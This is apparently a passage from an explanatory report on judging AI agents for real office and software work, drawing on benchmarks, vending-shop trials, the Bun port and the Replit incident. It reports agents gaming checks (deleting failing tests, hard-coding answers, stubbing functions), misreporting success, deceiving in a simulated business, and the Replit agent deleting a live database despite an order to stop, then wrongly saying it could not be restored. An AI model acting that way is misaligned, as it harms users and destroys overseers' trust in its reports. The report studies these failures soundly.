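Morris and colleagues propose measuring each model's strengths and weaknesses and recording them in a "jaggedness profile". The travel office can do something similar for its own job. It should divide the month by kind of work rather than by trip, because one weakness may affect all forty trips. For each kind of work, it should ask how anyone would know the agent had succeeded and what evidence exists about that kind of work.

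| Part of the job | How to check it | Where to find evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Find flights within the company's rules | Compare each flight with the rules | Repeated runs of the Lisbon request |
| Enter names, dates and payment details | Look up the reservation | Published booking tests, then the office's own runs |
| Work out what a vague request means | Ask the employee before paying | Old requests that an employee later clarified |
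| Keep to a shared budget | Compare the total with the accounts | A run on last month's spending |
| Choose between two teams' requests | Ask managers, who may disagree | Past disputes that managers settled |
| Win a refund from a hotel | Wait for the money, perhaps for weeks | Letters from past refund disputes |

The last two parts are the most doubtful. They are hard to check, so developers have probably had less chance to train for them, and the office would be slow to notice a failure. High scores in programming or mathematics are very weak evidence that the agent can do either. The parts that are easy to check also need evidence, since a model with a good overall score can be much weaker on travel bookings, as Claude Opus 5 was in Li and colleagues' tests.

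Testing the doubtful parts first makes sense because a few attempts can reveal a serious weakness. If the agent gets a kind of step right only 60% of the time, five attempts have a 92% chance of including at least one failure, compared with 2.5% if it gets the step right 99.5% of the time. An office that starts with flight searches could therefore spend a day watching the agent succeed without learning much about whether it can do the whole job.

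When the agent does badly at one part, dividing that part further may show the weakness is narrower than it seemed. In Kirgis and colleagues' study, the agents proposed reasonable ideas but judged them badly. The travel agent might likewise be good at working out what each team's trip would cost and which dates could move, but poor at deciding which team should go. The office could then let it prepare the options and leave the decision to a manager.

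## From clean tests to real working conditions

The travel office could test each part of the month's work separately and still overestimate the agent, because a test is usually tidier than the job. In a clean test, the request includes exact criteria for success, the agent can find everything it needs, nobody interferes, and software restores the records after each run. Ordinary work lacks some or all of these advantages.

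### What a clean test leaves out

| What the test leaves out | Example from the travel office | What can happen |
|---|---|---|
| Unclear goals | "Somewhere near the client" | The agent does the wrong job well |
| Missing information | An employee forgets to mention a visa | The agent guesses instead of asking |
| Other people | A director changes her mind after the agent has paid | Finished work becomes wrong |
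| Changing systems | A fare rises between the search and the payment | A sound plan no longer works |
| Scarce resources | Two teams share one budget | Early bookings use up money that later ones need |
| Irreversible mistakes | A non-refundable ticket to the wrong city | A second attempt doesn't undo the first |
| Results only a person can judge | A late flight the night before a presentation | Nobody notices the failure until someone complains |

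A test can hide an agent's tendency to guess when it lacks information. METR's original study of time horizons, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025), found that models often guessed when they could have looked something up. In one task, the instructions pointed to a file that explained how to use a program. The models typically guessed at the commands first and opened the file only after an error. But an agent booking a hotel room online won't get an error message if it wrongly guesses that an employee wants a room facing the street.

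### METR's messiness scores

METR gave its longer tasks a messiness score to measure the effect of such conditions. Two contractors and a researcher checked each task for 16 features, such as a changing environment, a limited resource or no way to verify an answer before submitting it. Each feature added one point, and no task scored above 8.

Messier tasks also tended to be longer, so Kwa and colleagues compared the success rate on each task with the rate expected for its length. Each extra point of messiness lowered success by about eight percentage points. At that rate, an agent that completes 80% of tasks with a messiness score of 3 would complete about 48% of equally long tasks with a score of 7.

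The office shouldn't extend this estimate to much higher messiness scores. It would give the same agent a success rate below zero at a score of 13, yet METR thinks writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15. The month of travel has roughly nine of the features, so it too is messier than anything METR scored. Messiness also explained only about a quarter of the variation left after allowing for length. METR chose features it expected to give current models trouble, which may have made the effect look larger than a neutral list would have.

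Between January 2023 and May 2025, agents' success rates on tasks that take a person less than an hour rose by 40 percentage points in both the messier and the tidier half. This is good evidence that progress had not stopped on messy work. But these were all software and machine-learning tasks, so the result doesn't show that agents are improving equally fast at settling a dispute between two teams.

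Making a task messier can help an agent. METR changed a task of finding a fact in a folder of documents by giving the files and folders meaningless names and removing the name of the report that contained the answer from the question. People needed 53 minutes instead of 24, but the success rate of o1, an OpenAI model from 2024, rose from 34% to 50%. The original question had mentioned "the AR report", but the name in the document was "ARA report", so o1 often searched for the wrong name, found nothing and guessed. Without the name, it searched more widely. METR tried this with only one task, but the result shows that people can't always predict which difficulties will affect an agent.

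### Faults, awkward requests and wrong records

A stress test keeps the task the same and makes the conditions worse. *ReliabilityBench* (Gupta, 2025) did this with 20 simple tasks in scheduling, travel, customer support and online shopping. One was to book the cheapest flight from London to Paris for a passenger called Bob. Gupta reworded the requests, added irrelevant details and inserted corrections partway through. In some runs, the tools also timed out, returned incomplete data or rejected requests that came too quickly.

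Gemini 2.0 Flash, an older Google model, succeeded in 96.9% of runs with the original wording and 88.1% with the most heavily altered requests. When faults were added to the altered requests, it succeeded in 84%. Rewording affected GPT-4o about as much. The direction of the change matches what Rabanser and colleagues found about reworded instructions, but Gemini's drop from rewording alone amounts to only 14 more failures in 160 runs, all on the same 20 tasks.

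Gupta also found that agents succeeded in 98.75% of runs when tools timed out, but in 93.75% when tools refused rapid requests. The lower rate was apparently due to some agents giving up instead of waiting. The difference is four runs in 80, too few to rank the faults with any confidence.

Li and colleagues' 507 business tasks are closer to real office work. In the travel and hospitality tasks, an agent has to follow a policy of nearly 3,700 words, work across eight company systems and take about nine actions. An agent that changes the right booking but also opens a duplicate complaint fails the final check of the company's records.

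Li and colleagues sorted the failed runs of 14 models by the most visible problem. On average, about 80% of failures involved trouble with tools, such as a search that found nothing or an action that the system refused. For Claude Opus 5, the share was 96%. The agents failed to recover from these problems and sometimes carried on as if the action had worked. The labels describe visible problems and don't prove what caused them. Still, a buyer can't learn about the most common kind of failure in this test from a demonstration in which every search succeeds.

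In another 10% of failures, the agent left the wrong change in the records, sometimes while reporting success. Many failed runs ended normally after the agent had made valid changes. A manager who read only the agent's closing messages would therefore count some failures as successes.

Even this test is cleaner than a real booking desk. The simulated customers never misremember a date, change their goals or become uncooperative, and the researchers excluded tasks with more than one defensible outcome. The travel company's entire database has 98 rows. In 477 of the 507 tasks, the check also doesn't cover what the agent tells the customer, so an agent could cancel the right room, tell the guest that the booking still stood, and pass. All of these choices make the results easier to reproduce, but most probably also make the scores higher than the agent would earn in an office with ordinary customers.

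### Work that a client would accept

A stricter test is whether somebody would pay for the result. Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) built such a test, the *Remote Labor Index*, from real freelance projects in fields including architecture, product design, video and data analysis. Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index* describes 240 projects representing over 6,000 hours of professional work worth more than $140,000, an average of about 25 hours and $600 each. Human judges compare the agent's work with what a paid professional delivered and count it as a success only if they consider it at least as good.

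At the launch in October 2025, the best agent, Manus, succeeded on 2.5% of projects, which is six out of 240. GPT-5 managed 1.7%, according to UNU's *Beyond the Hype*. By July 2026, Claude Fable 5, a newer Anthropic model, had reached 15.8%, as Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports. (Import AI (2026), a newsletter, gives 16.1%.)

This sixfold rise reflects better working conditions as well as better models. The Center for AI Safety, which developed the test with Scale AI, now gives agents a computer with more than 30 professional programs and up to 24 hours per project. A second agent criticises each draft, and the first revises it. Claude Fable 5 also had a budget of $150 per project, compared with $50 for the other new models, because it costs more to run.

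The Center for AI Safety tried to replace the human judges with an AI system, which it had adjusted to match human verdicts on earlier models. On the newest models, this judge was far too generous:

| Model | Accepted by human judges | Accepted by the AI judge |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% | 17.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% | 18.8% |

In one project, GPT-5.5 had to design a bathroom and deliver both a 3D model and realistic pictures of it. It used an image generator to make a good-looking picture, but the 3D model was crude and malformed. A judge had to open the 3D file to see this. Programmers face a related problem when code passes its tests but a project's maintainers won't accept it.

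Unlike with METR's software tasks, agents also did no worse on projects that had taken professionals longer, and they may have done slightly better. A skilled person can transcribe music quickly, but these agents still can't do it. A model can make some digital art in minutes that would take a person hours. Each of the three newest models succeeded on only 15 to 38 projects, so length could have a modest effect that these results don't show. The results are still a good reason not to use a time horizon from software to predict success in design or video work.

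The standard of quality is high, but the working conditions are fairly clean. Brand and Burnham point out in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (2026) that the projects are well defined and relatively self-contained, so even a high score wouldn't mean that an agent could take over a whole profession. An agent that could design every bathroom in the test might still struggle with a client who rejects the design and cuts the budget.

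*Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026) examines ordinary office writing and analysis. It draws on more than 60,000 evaluations from experienced workers, covering over 6,000 tasks based on a US government list of what jobs involve. The study found that AI was improving gradually across a broad range of tasks, with few sudden jumps in narrow areas. This suggests that an office that repeats its trials is more likely to see steady gains than a sudden transformation. However, the study included only text-based tasks that a language model could attempt, while a travel coordinator's work also includes waiting for replies, chasing refunds and remembering what happened last week.

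### A simulated shop and a real one

Andon Labs, a company that tests AI safety, has had agents run vending businesses both in simulation and in real offices. The second version of its simulation, Vending-Bench, lasts a simulated year. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* explains that this version adds dishonest suppliers, late deliveries and customers who demand refunds. An agent's score is the money it has at the end, averaged over five runs.

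TechRadar's *Claude surprised researchers by running a vending machine business* reports that GPT-5.2 finished with $3,591, Gemini 3 with $5,478 and Claude Opus 4.6 with $8,017. Andon Labs estimates that a strong human strategy could make about $63,000, nearly eight times as much as Claude Opus 4.6 did. In a later test, Claude Opus 5 averaged $11,182. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) reports that three agents competed with one another in that test, so its balance isn't directly comparable with the earlier ones.

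The final balance also doesn't show how the agents made their money, so an owner who saw only $11,182 would think the year had gone well. Claude Opus 4.6 agreed to refund a customer for an expired chocolate bar and then kept the money. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* reports that Claude Opus 5 invented supplier bids, broke agreements with rival agents and ignored complaints that should have led to refunds.

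The real shop was Project Vend, which began as a small fridge, some baskets and a payment tablet in Anthropic's San Francisco office. Anthropic had an agent running Claude Sonnet 3.7 manage it for about a month in spring 2025, while people from Andon Labs restocked the shelves. This was the agent that invented a payment account and sold metal cubes at a loss. It also passed up an offer of $100 for a six-pack of a soft drink that costs $15 online, and charged $3 for cans of cola next to a staff fridge that stocked it for free.

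The shop lost money, partly because the agent didn't reliably learn from its mistakes. Employees kept talking it into discounts. When one employee pointed out that nearly all the shop's customers were entitled to the staff discount, the agent announced that it would get rid of discount codes, then brought them back within days. Its success in finding a supplier of Dutch chocolate milk gave no reason to expect these failures.

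Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes a second phase, run with Claude Sonnet 4 and later Sonnet 4.5. The agent could now see what it had paid for each item, keep records of its customers and use a web browser. Its instructions also required it to check prices and delivery times before quoting them. Loss-making weeks largely disappeared, and the business opened machines in New York and London. One internal message listed revenue so far as $2,649, against a quarterly target of $15,000.

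Anthropic also appointed a second agent as chief executive to impose discipline. Discounts fell by about 80%, but the new agent approved about eight times as many requests for lenient treatment as it refused, and refunds tripled. Anthropic thinks the business may have become profitable despite this manager, which ran on the same model as the shopkeeper and had many of the same blind spots.

People kept finding weaknesses. The agents were ready to sign a contract to sell onions at a fixed future price until an employee told them that US law forbids such contracts. After a report of shoplifting, the shopkeeper tried to hire an employee as a guard for $10 an hour, well below California's minimum wage. In a trial at the Wall Street Journal's offices, an agent started with $1,000 and went broke buying things that included a PlayStation 5, several bottles of wine and a live fish, according to Futurism.

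These results don't measure how much harder reality is than simulation, because the real shops used older models than the best simulated shops did. Many of the real customers were also trying to break the system for fun. Most travel offices have nobody like that, though some of their employees may well try to talk an agent into booking business class. The more general lesson is that real people found failures that the designers hadn't thought to test for.

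### When a clean test understates an agent

Real working conditions can also help an agent in ways that many tests don't allow. A company can connect the agent to its calendars, write better instructions after each mistake and have someone answer questions.

Kwa and colleagues called their results a reasonable lower bound because they spent little time adapting the scaffold to most of the models. More than 80% of the successful runs also cost less than a tenth of what a human expert would have charged, so a company could have paid for extra attempts and checks and still saved money. METR now adjusts its scaffold for each new model, so its recent figures are probably less of an underestimate.

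Knowing the background to a job matters too. When METR timed people on problems from its own software, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained it. Models performed about as well as the contractors' times predicted, but worse than the staff's times predicted. An agent with access to a project's history might do better, as a new employee does after a few weeks, but this experiment didn't test that.

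Other evidence comes from systems that people have improved over time. The Center for AI Safety found that its critic agent led to better freelance work. After extra training by Li and colleagues, Qwen3.8-27B performed roughly as well as GPT-6 Astra, which succeeded in 58% of attempts. Anthropic considered the compulsory checks among the most effective changes in Project Vend.

So it is likely that a well-prepared agent will often beat its score on a generic test. It is much less clear how much each kind of help adds. Project Vend changed the model, the tools and the instructions, while the staff also grew tired of asking for discounts. The Center for AI Safety didn't publish a comparison of results with and without the critic. Li and colleagues' model practised in the same kind of simulated company later used to test it, so its gain might be smaller in a real one.

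### Discounting a clean result

No single discount can turn every agent's test score into its success rate in real use. Gupta suggests expecting 70% to 80% in real use from an agent that scores 90% in a test, which may be about right for some agents. But in Li and colleagues' test, Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded in 69% of attempts at retail tasks and 8% of attempts at car insurance tasks, with the same scaffold and the same kind of customer. METR's scrambled folder raised o1's success rate by 16 percentage points.

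The office can do better by listing the differences between the test and its own work, then testing the two that seem most likely to cause expensive failures. Suppose the agent handles 18 of 20 trips correctly when the requests are tidy, and the office is most concerned about travellers who change their plans after booking and teams that share a budget. The office then repeats the 20 requests with each complication in turn, using invented bookings so that no money is at risk. The agent gets 11 right when travellers change their plans and 17 right with a shared budget.

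The drop from 18 to 17 could easily be chance, but the drop to 11 probably isn't. If a third of the company's travellers change their plans, the agent should handle about 78% of trips correctly, and if only one in five do, about 83%. Both estimates are rough, since 20 trips are a small sample and a trip with both complications might go worse than either result suggests.

The list should also include differences that make the real work easier for the agent than the test. If employees will be available to answer its questions on the job, the office should let it ask them questions during the test.

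## From a working prototype to software that can be maintained

Suppose the head of the travel office asks an agent to build a small web application instead of making bookings. Employees will use it to request trips, managers will approve them, and each department will be able to see its remaining budget. An hour later the application works, and nobody in the office has read the code.

Vibe coding means building software by describing it to an AI and accepting code one has not read closely. Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, coined the phrase in February 2025. Vibe coding can produce a striking prototype in minutes, so people easily come to expect the agent to deliver a finished product almost as fast.

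### What a prototype proves

A working prototype shows that one path through the program currently works for one user. The head of the office has requested a trip, approved it and seen the budget go down. This is useful because employees can try the tool and complain about its design before anyone spends much on it.

The office needs more than a working prototype before it can rely on the tool. The tool must be secure, so that an employee can't read a colleague's passport details by changing a number in the web address. It must handle rare inputs, such as a flight across the Pacific that lands, by local time, before it takes off. Approved trips must survive a crash or a bad update. Next year, a programmer who has never seen the code may have to add train travel without breaking the flight features. Somebody also has to notice when the approval emails stop going out, find the cause and fix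 it.

### Passing the tests and being accepted

Programmers check much of their code with automated tests, which run it on chosen inputs and compare the results with the right answers. METR has twice measured how often code that passes such tests would satisfy a careful reviewer.

The first comparison, in METR's *Research Update* (2025), used 18 real tasks from two large open-source projects. The projects' maintainers had needed between 20 minutes and four hours for each task, with an average of 1.3 hours. An agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the maintainers' tests in 38% of its runs. METR's staff then read 15 of its submissions and judged that none were usable by the projects without further work.

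| Problem | Submissions that failed the tests (11) | Submissions that passed the tests (4) |
|---|---|---|
| Main function missing or wrong | 100% | 25% |
| Too few tests of its own | 91% | 100% |
| Poor or missing documentation | 89% | 75% |
| Formatting errors | 73% | 75% |
| Other weaknesses, such as code that is hard to read | 64% | 50% |

Passing the tests was good evidence that the main function worked, but hardly any evidence about the rest. The last column has only four submissions, so the exact percentages mean little.

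The rejected work still had some value. METR estimated that a person would need about 26 minutes to repair a submission that had passed the tests, a third of the average time for doing a task from scratch. Its figures imply about 48 minutes for one that had failed. METR calls these estimates very rough. It also notes that it used a basic scaffold and that both projects have unusually high standards, so a small company might have accepted more of the code.

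In the second study, METR (2026) asked four maintainers from three open-source projects to review 296 changes written by five models released between mid-2024 and late 2025. The tasks came from SWE-bench Verified, a version of the SWE-bench test that people had checked for faulty problems. Of the 296 changes, 265 had passed the automated tests. The maintainers decided whether they would merge each change, meaning add it to the project, without knowing whether a person or an AI had written it.

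The maintainers also reviewed 47 changes that people had written and the projects had already merged. They accepted only 68% of these, so a rejection doesn't always mean the work was bad. METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 68%, which turns a rate of 34% into a score of 50%. Even after this adjustment, maintainers would have turned down about half of the AI changes that passed the tests. On average, the models scored 24 percentage points lower when maintainers judged the work than when software did.

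Some of the rejected changes were merely untidy or ignored the project's conventions, but others broke code elsewhere or did not fix the reported problem. The tasks were also small. The human-written solutions changed about 17 lines on average, so a reviewer had far less to object to than in a whole application.

The study was harder on the agents than ordinary work would be, because they had one attempt and couldn't respond to a reviewer. People usually revise their work several times before a project accepts it. But METR told the maintainers to overlook missing tests, which made acceptance easier. METR doesn't claim that agents can't write acceptable code, and thinks better instructions could fix many of the faults. The evidence that acceptance was improving more slowly than test scores was weak, and it largely disappeared when METR counted only models that had been the best when they were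 released.

Tests can also reject good work. OpenAI points out that programmers often write tests for one particular change, so the tests may fail a different solution that works equally well. METR's maintainers found such a mistake in only one of 27 cases they checked. OpenAI also warns in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) that the test collection is increasingly contaminated, because some of its problems were in models' training data, and recommends a newer one.

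### When an agent has to extend its own code

The office will want to change its tool after a few weeks, and a single task can't show how well the first version will accommodate the changes. *SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) tested this by having agents build programs in stages, using 36 problems with 196 stages ("checkpoints") in total. At each checkpoint, the agent receives a new requirement and its own code from the previous checkpoint, but not the earlier conversation.

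One problem asks the agent to build a tool that searches program files. At first, the tool only has to search files written in the programming language Python. Over the next four checkpoints, the agent has to add two more languages, a more flexible kind of search, automatic corrections and finally three further languages. If the agent designs the first version to work only with Python, it will have to rewrite much of the code at the second checkpoint and again at the fifth. The agent never sees the tests, and it gets no instructions on how to organise the code.

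None of the 15 models passed every checkpoint of any problem. The best, GPT-5.5, passed 14.8% of checkpoints, or 29 out of 196. A checkpoint counts only if the new code passes every test and everything built earlier still works, so an unrepaired mistake at the second checkpoint makes all the later ones fail. GPT-5.5 passed 28.1% when the tests from earlier checkpoints were ignored, and 66.8% when only the main functions described in the instructions were tested. A demonstration would mostly show those main functions, so someone watching could easily think the program was finished.

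Orlanski and colleagues also measured how the code changed. One measure, erosion, is the share of a program's complexity that sits in its most complicated functions. (A function is a named block of code that does one job.) They first give each function *f* a weight:

mass(*f*) = CC(*f*) × √SLOC(*f*)

Erosion is the share of a program's total mass that is in functions with a cyclomatic complexity (CC) above 10. CC counts the independent routes through a function's branches, and a function's mass is its CC multiplied by the square root of its number of lines of code (SLOC). Suppose a program has one function with 25 lines and a CC of 4, and another with 100 lines and a CC of 20. Their masses are 20 and 200, so erosion is 200/220, or 91%. Programmers usually find such a program hard to change because nearly all the difficult logic is in one place.

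Erosion rose over the course of 77% of the agents' attempts. Claude Opus 4.7 kept adding options to the main function of one program until it had grown from 38 lines to 240. The second measure, verbosity, is the share of lines that are duplicated or wasteful, and it rose in about as many attempts. For comparison, the researchers collected 473 open-source projects:

| | Agents' code | Open-source projects |
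|---|---|---|
| Average erosion | 0.68 | 0.34 |
| Average verbosity | 0.44 | 0.19 |
| Share in which erosion rose | 77% | 53% |

Orlanski and colleagues also calculate that erosion grew about five times as fast in the agents' code as in the human projects. That comparison is less convincing, because an agent's checkpoint adds a whole feature, while a single recorded change to a human project may fix one line. The open-source projects also belong to people who chose to publish their code, and many have had years of tidying.

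Instructions to avoid bloated code lowered average erosion and verbosity a lot. GPT-5.5's erosion fell from 0.49 to 0.21, below the human average, and its verbosity fell from 0.32 to 0.21. The code still usually got worse from one checkpoint to the next, though. The instructions also didn't make the programs work better, and GPT-5.5 passed only 9.2% of checkpoints with them. This suggests that messy code wasn't the main reason for failing later checkpoints, but no problem had more than eight checkpoints, and messy code may take longer than that to cause failures. The study is good evidence that agents' code tends to deteriorate as they extend it, but it doesn't show how much extra work this makes for the people who have to maintain it.

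### A browser and a compiler

AI companies have published much larger projects. In January 2026, Cursor, which makes a programming tool, described a web browser that hundreds of agents had built in close to a week, writing more than a million lines of code. Cursor's engineers chose the goal and, after several other ways of organizing the agents had failed, had some plan the work while others carried it out. The agents could use the public standards that specify how browsers should handle web pages.

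Programmers who downloaded the code soon reported that they could not compile it into a program that runs. They also objected to Cursor's phrase "from scratch", because the browser used existing components, including parts of another browser project. After Cursor repaired the code, Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI, ran the browser and got recognisable pages with visible faults. The agents had produced a real prototype of something very difficult, but it was nowhere near safe enough to use for banking, and a million lines of code is a lot for anyone to inspect.

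A month later, Anthropic's Nicholas Carlini described a compiler for the programming language C. Sixteen agents running Claude Opus 4.6 wrote its 100,000 lines in about two weeks, at a cost of about $20,000. A compiler has a precise job, and the agents could check their work against large existing collections of tests and against GCC, a long-established compiler. Carlini left the compiler's code to the agents and put much of his effort into the tests and feedback that kept them on course.

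The compiler passed about 99% of the tests in most of the test collections and could build the Linux operating system, though on ordinary PCs it relied on GCC for a small part of that job. The programs it produced ran more slowly than GCC's, even with GCC's speed improvements switched off. One of the first outside complaints was that it couldn't compile the traditional beginner's program, "Hello world", because it failed to find some standard files on that user's computer. Carlini also reported that, towards the end, new features and repairs often broke things that already worked. This is a bad sign for future maintenance, and Orlanski and colleagues' strict scoring penalises the same fault.

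Gorman (2026), in *The Secret To Long-Horizon Agent Autonomy?*, dismisses both projects as software that "didn't work". Gorman, who trains software developers, gives no evidence for this claim, and it is unfair to a compiler that could build Linux. He is more convincing when he warns that agents sometimes delete a failing test or hard-code the expected answer, then carry on as if they had succeeded.

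### Half a million lines in eleven days

The strongest of the three cases is Bun, a program that runs software written in JavaScript, the main programming language of the web. Anthropic bought Bun in December 2025. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Sumner (2026) describes how he used an early version of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 to move Bun's 535,496 lines of code from the programming language Zig to Rust, another programming language. Sumner created Bun and now works at Anthropic, so he is reporting on his employer's own model.

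Bun kept having memory errors, such as using a piece of memory after the program had freed it. Rust's compiler rejects code that contains many of these mistakes. Sumner wanted the new version to have the same structure as the old one and behave exactly like it, leaving improvements to the code for later.

He spent about three hours discussing with Claude how to translate Zig's patterns into Rust, and this produced a written guide. Another set of agents worked out when each piece of memory should be released. He then tried the process on three files before starting on all 1,448. For each piece of work, one agent wrote the code and at least two others reviewed it for faults. The reviewers saw the change but not the first agent's reasoning, and were told to assume the code was wrong. At the peak, 64 agents worked at once.

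The first attempts went badly. Within about two minutes, agents were using commands that interfered with one another's unfinished work, so Sumner had Claude forbid those commands. Later, when he wanted every part of the program to compile, agents replaced difficult functions with empty ones until he tightened the reviewers' instructions. He used about 50 of these automated workflows over 11 days, and spent most of that time watching them, reading their output and changing the process when it went wrong.

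Once the code compiled, the agents worked through Bun's existing tests. Two days after the first full test run, the number of failing test files had fallen from 972 to 23. The full suite of more than 60,000 tests, with over a million individual checks, eventually passed on all six platforms that Bun supports. Sumner confirmed that the tests were running and that the agents had not deleted or skipped any. The model use would have cost about $165,000 at Anthropic's normal prices. He estimates that three engineers who knew the code would have needed about a year.

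That estimate may overstate how much the AI helped, since nobody tried the job without it. But even if three engineers could have done it in three months, finishing in 11 days with one engineer in charge would still be remarkable.

### Why a port is a favourable case

Porting a program, which means moving it to another language without changing what it does, gives agents advantages that most projects lack. Agents could use the old version of Bun to answer almost every question about what the new one should do. An agent that wasn't sure how Bun should treat an odd file name could look at the Zig code. But an agent building the office's travel tool might have to guess whether a manager may approve her own trip.

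Bun's tests helped because they are written in TypeScript, which Bun runs, so they could check the Rust version without being rewritten. Willison (2026) calls this a crucial enabling factor. Agents could find out within hours that something was wrong, and the compiler's roughly 16,000 error messages gave them a list of problems to fix. By contrast, the agents in Orlanski and colleagues' study had to work from written instructions without seeing the tests.

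The work was also easy to split among many agents working at once, because most files had an obvious counterpart in the old program, although fitting the translated files together was harder. Users could keep using the Zig version until the new one was ready, so a failed port would have cost money but left them no worse off.

Paul Dix, whom Willison quotes, thinks people overstate the importance of the existing version. He says AI can produce highly complex software for anyone who can build a system for checking it and direct the AI properly. He may be right, but for much software, building that system is a large part of the job. Bun had accumulated its tests over years. For the travel tool, someone would first have to decide what the right answers are, and the finished tool could still lack a feature that nobody thought to test for.

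### How the port has fared

Sumner reported in July that the port had introduced 19 known faults, all since fixed. Most came from code that looked almost the same in both languages but behaved differently. In one case, necessary code was inside a check that Rust removes from the version sent to users. The developers' own version kept the check, so the fault didn't appear there.

Even a huge collection of tests missed another fault, because only rare inputs triggered it. An agent had left a temporary number in the code, with a comment that someone should replace it later. This number reduced how many long file names Bun could store from 8.4 million to 270,272. Almost no test would need that many, but some real projects exceeded the limit and Bun crashed.

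Anthropic put the Rust version of Bun into Claude Code, its programming agent, on 17 June. Willison found evidence of this in his own copy, which contained a version number that Bun hadn't yet released publicly and the names of 563 Rust files. Sumner writes that Claude Code started 10% faster on Linux and that otherwise "barely anyone noticed".

Some outside evidence also comes from Prisma, a company that runs customers' applications on Bun. With the old version, Prisma had encountered memory leaks and database connections that didn't recover after a pause. It tested the Rust version against the same problems, found that it handled them perfectly, and chose it for its new hosting service. Prisma is only one company, and it has a reason to defend its choice. But it tested for failures it had encountered under real load, so its results are more informative than another run of Bun's own tests.

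The first stable Rust version came out on 20 August, according to *Bun 1.4* (2026), more than three months after Sumner merged the code. The team spent part of that time on 11 rounds of security review by an AI tool and on continuous testing with strange inputs, and people reviewed the resulting fixes. The 11 days therefore measure how long it took to get a version that passed its tests, not one that the team was ready to recommend to everybody.

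Bun's developers claim over 2,900 fixes in that release, but the figure covers everything since the previous major version, including much work unrelated to the port. In July, Sumner gave a better figure when he counted 128 faults that were present in the last Zig version and gone from the new one. *Bun v1.4.1* (2026) followed on 4 September and fixed 202 more issues. Its summary doesn't separate faults caused by the port from older ones, so it doesn't show whether the port made Bun more reliable overall, though nothing published so far suggests that the port was a failure.

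It will take longer to learn whether people can keep changing the code. Sumner says the new version feels very similar to the old one, and that anyone who understood the Zig code will understand the Rust. This is plausible, because he had the agents copy a structure that people had designed. For the same reason, Bun is weak evidence about whether agents can design a large program that people will find easy to maintain.

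### The Replit incident

Software that holds live data can do much more damage when it fails than a prototype can. Jason Lemkin runs SaaStr, a community for software founders. In July 2025, he began building an application with Replit, a service whose agent writes and runs software from a user's descriptions, and posted about the project as he worked.

Lemkin had a prototype within hours and called Replit the most addictive app he had used since childhood. He soon ran up more than $600 in extra charges in under four days, on top of a $25 monthly plan. By then the application held real records about executives and companies. He also began to notice problems, including invented data and false reports about whether the software worked.

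A little over a week into the project, he told the agent to make no more changes without permission. The agent still ran commands that deleted the live database, which held records on about 1,200 executives and nearly as many companies. It then told him he couldn't restore the data, but he tried anyway and succeeded.

Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, apologised and called the deletion unacceptable. The company offered Lemkin a refund and promised to find out what had happened. It also began separating the development database from the one holding live data. In addition, it worked on an easier way to restore backups and a mode in which users could plan with the agent without letting it change the code.

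Lemkin's early success gave him good reason to think that the agent could build screens and features. But he couldn't infer from it whether the agent would obey an order to stop, because he had not yet given one, or how it would treat valuable data, because the prototype had none. Replit's response also suggests that the main fault was that a mistake made during development could reach the live data. Any programmer, human or AI, will sometimes run the wrong command, so a well-designed service prevents this. Denying the agent permission to delete the database protects the data much better than an instruction in a chat window.

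### More code than finished software

If agents make writing code much faster but leave the rest of the work to people, code should increase more than finished products. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) found this pattern. As MIT Sloan reported in September, AI raised programmers' coding activity by as much as 180%, but releases of new software versions by only 30%. Downloads did not rise to match.

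At the top of that range, programmers would be doing 2.8 times as much coding for 1.3 times as many releases, so each release would involve more than twice as much activity. Checking, correcting and combining the extra code could explain this, and METR's maintainers rejected much of the code they saw. But releases might also have become larger, and agents may record many small changes where a person would have recorded one. Downloads also depend on demand, and users may not need another expense tracker.

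A 30% rise in releases is still a substantial gain, but a manager shouldn't expect a team that writes nearly three times as much code to produce three times as much useful software. For the same reason, the number of screens the agent has built is a poor measure of the travel office's progress.

### Where vibe coding makes sense

Much useful software doesn't need to meet the standards of Bun or a browser. Karpathy recommended vibe coding for throwaway weekend projects. If one person will use a program, can see whether the result is right and would lose nothing by deleting it, most production requirements don't apply. The planet-tracking tool that Answer.AI's Whitaker built from his phone was this kind of software.

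Suppose the office wants to turn last year's 500 itineraries into one spreadsheet. An agent could write a program for this in a few minutes, working on a copy of the files. The office could compare the total with its accounts, check 20 trips by hand, and then throw the program away. It wouldn't matter if the code was badly organised, since nobody would extend it.

A prototype can also answer a question about permanent software, even if the prototype's code is never used again. Willison wanted to know how much memory a service would need to open web pages automatically, using a feature introduced in Bun 1.4. He had Claude Code build a prototype and measured memory use of between 192 and 256 megabytes for complex pages.

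Even a program that only one person uses can leak passport numbers if it sends them to the wrong place, or spend money if it can reach the company's bank account. Small programs also tend to become permanent. A colleague asks for a copy, then a department starts to depend on it, and nobody ever decides that the experiment is over. Lemkin's project grew from an experiment into something with records worth protecting in a little over a week.

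### A short test of readiness

The office should therefore check its travel tool before a second person relies on it, and again before it holds anything hard to replace. These checks take an afternoon or two and need someone with programming experience, who should work on a copy of the tool with invented data.

1. Log in as an ordinary employee and try to open a colleague's trip, approve one's own request and see another department's budget.
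2. Enter awkward cases, including a traveller with only one name, a trip with no return date and the same request sent twice.
3. Delete the test database and restore it from a backup. A backup that nobody has ever restored may turn out to be empty.
4. Ask someone who did not build the tool to explain how an approval works and change one rule. If they can't do it with an agent's help, the office will struggle to repair the tool in an emergency.
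5. Have the agent add a feature, such as train travel, and then repeat every earlier check. An agent that breaks flights while adding trains will probably do something similar next month.
6. Switch off the email service and see who notices, how they find the cause and whether the missing approvals go out afterwards.
7. Find out which live systems the agent itself can reach, and remove any permission it does not need.

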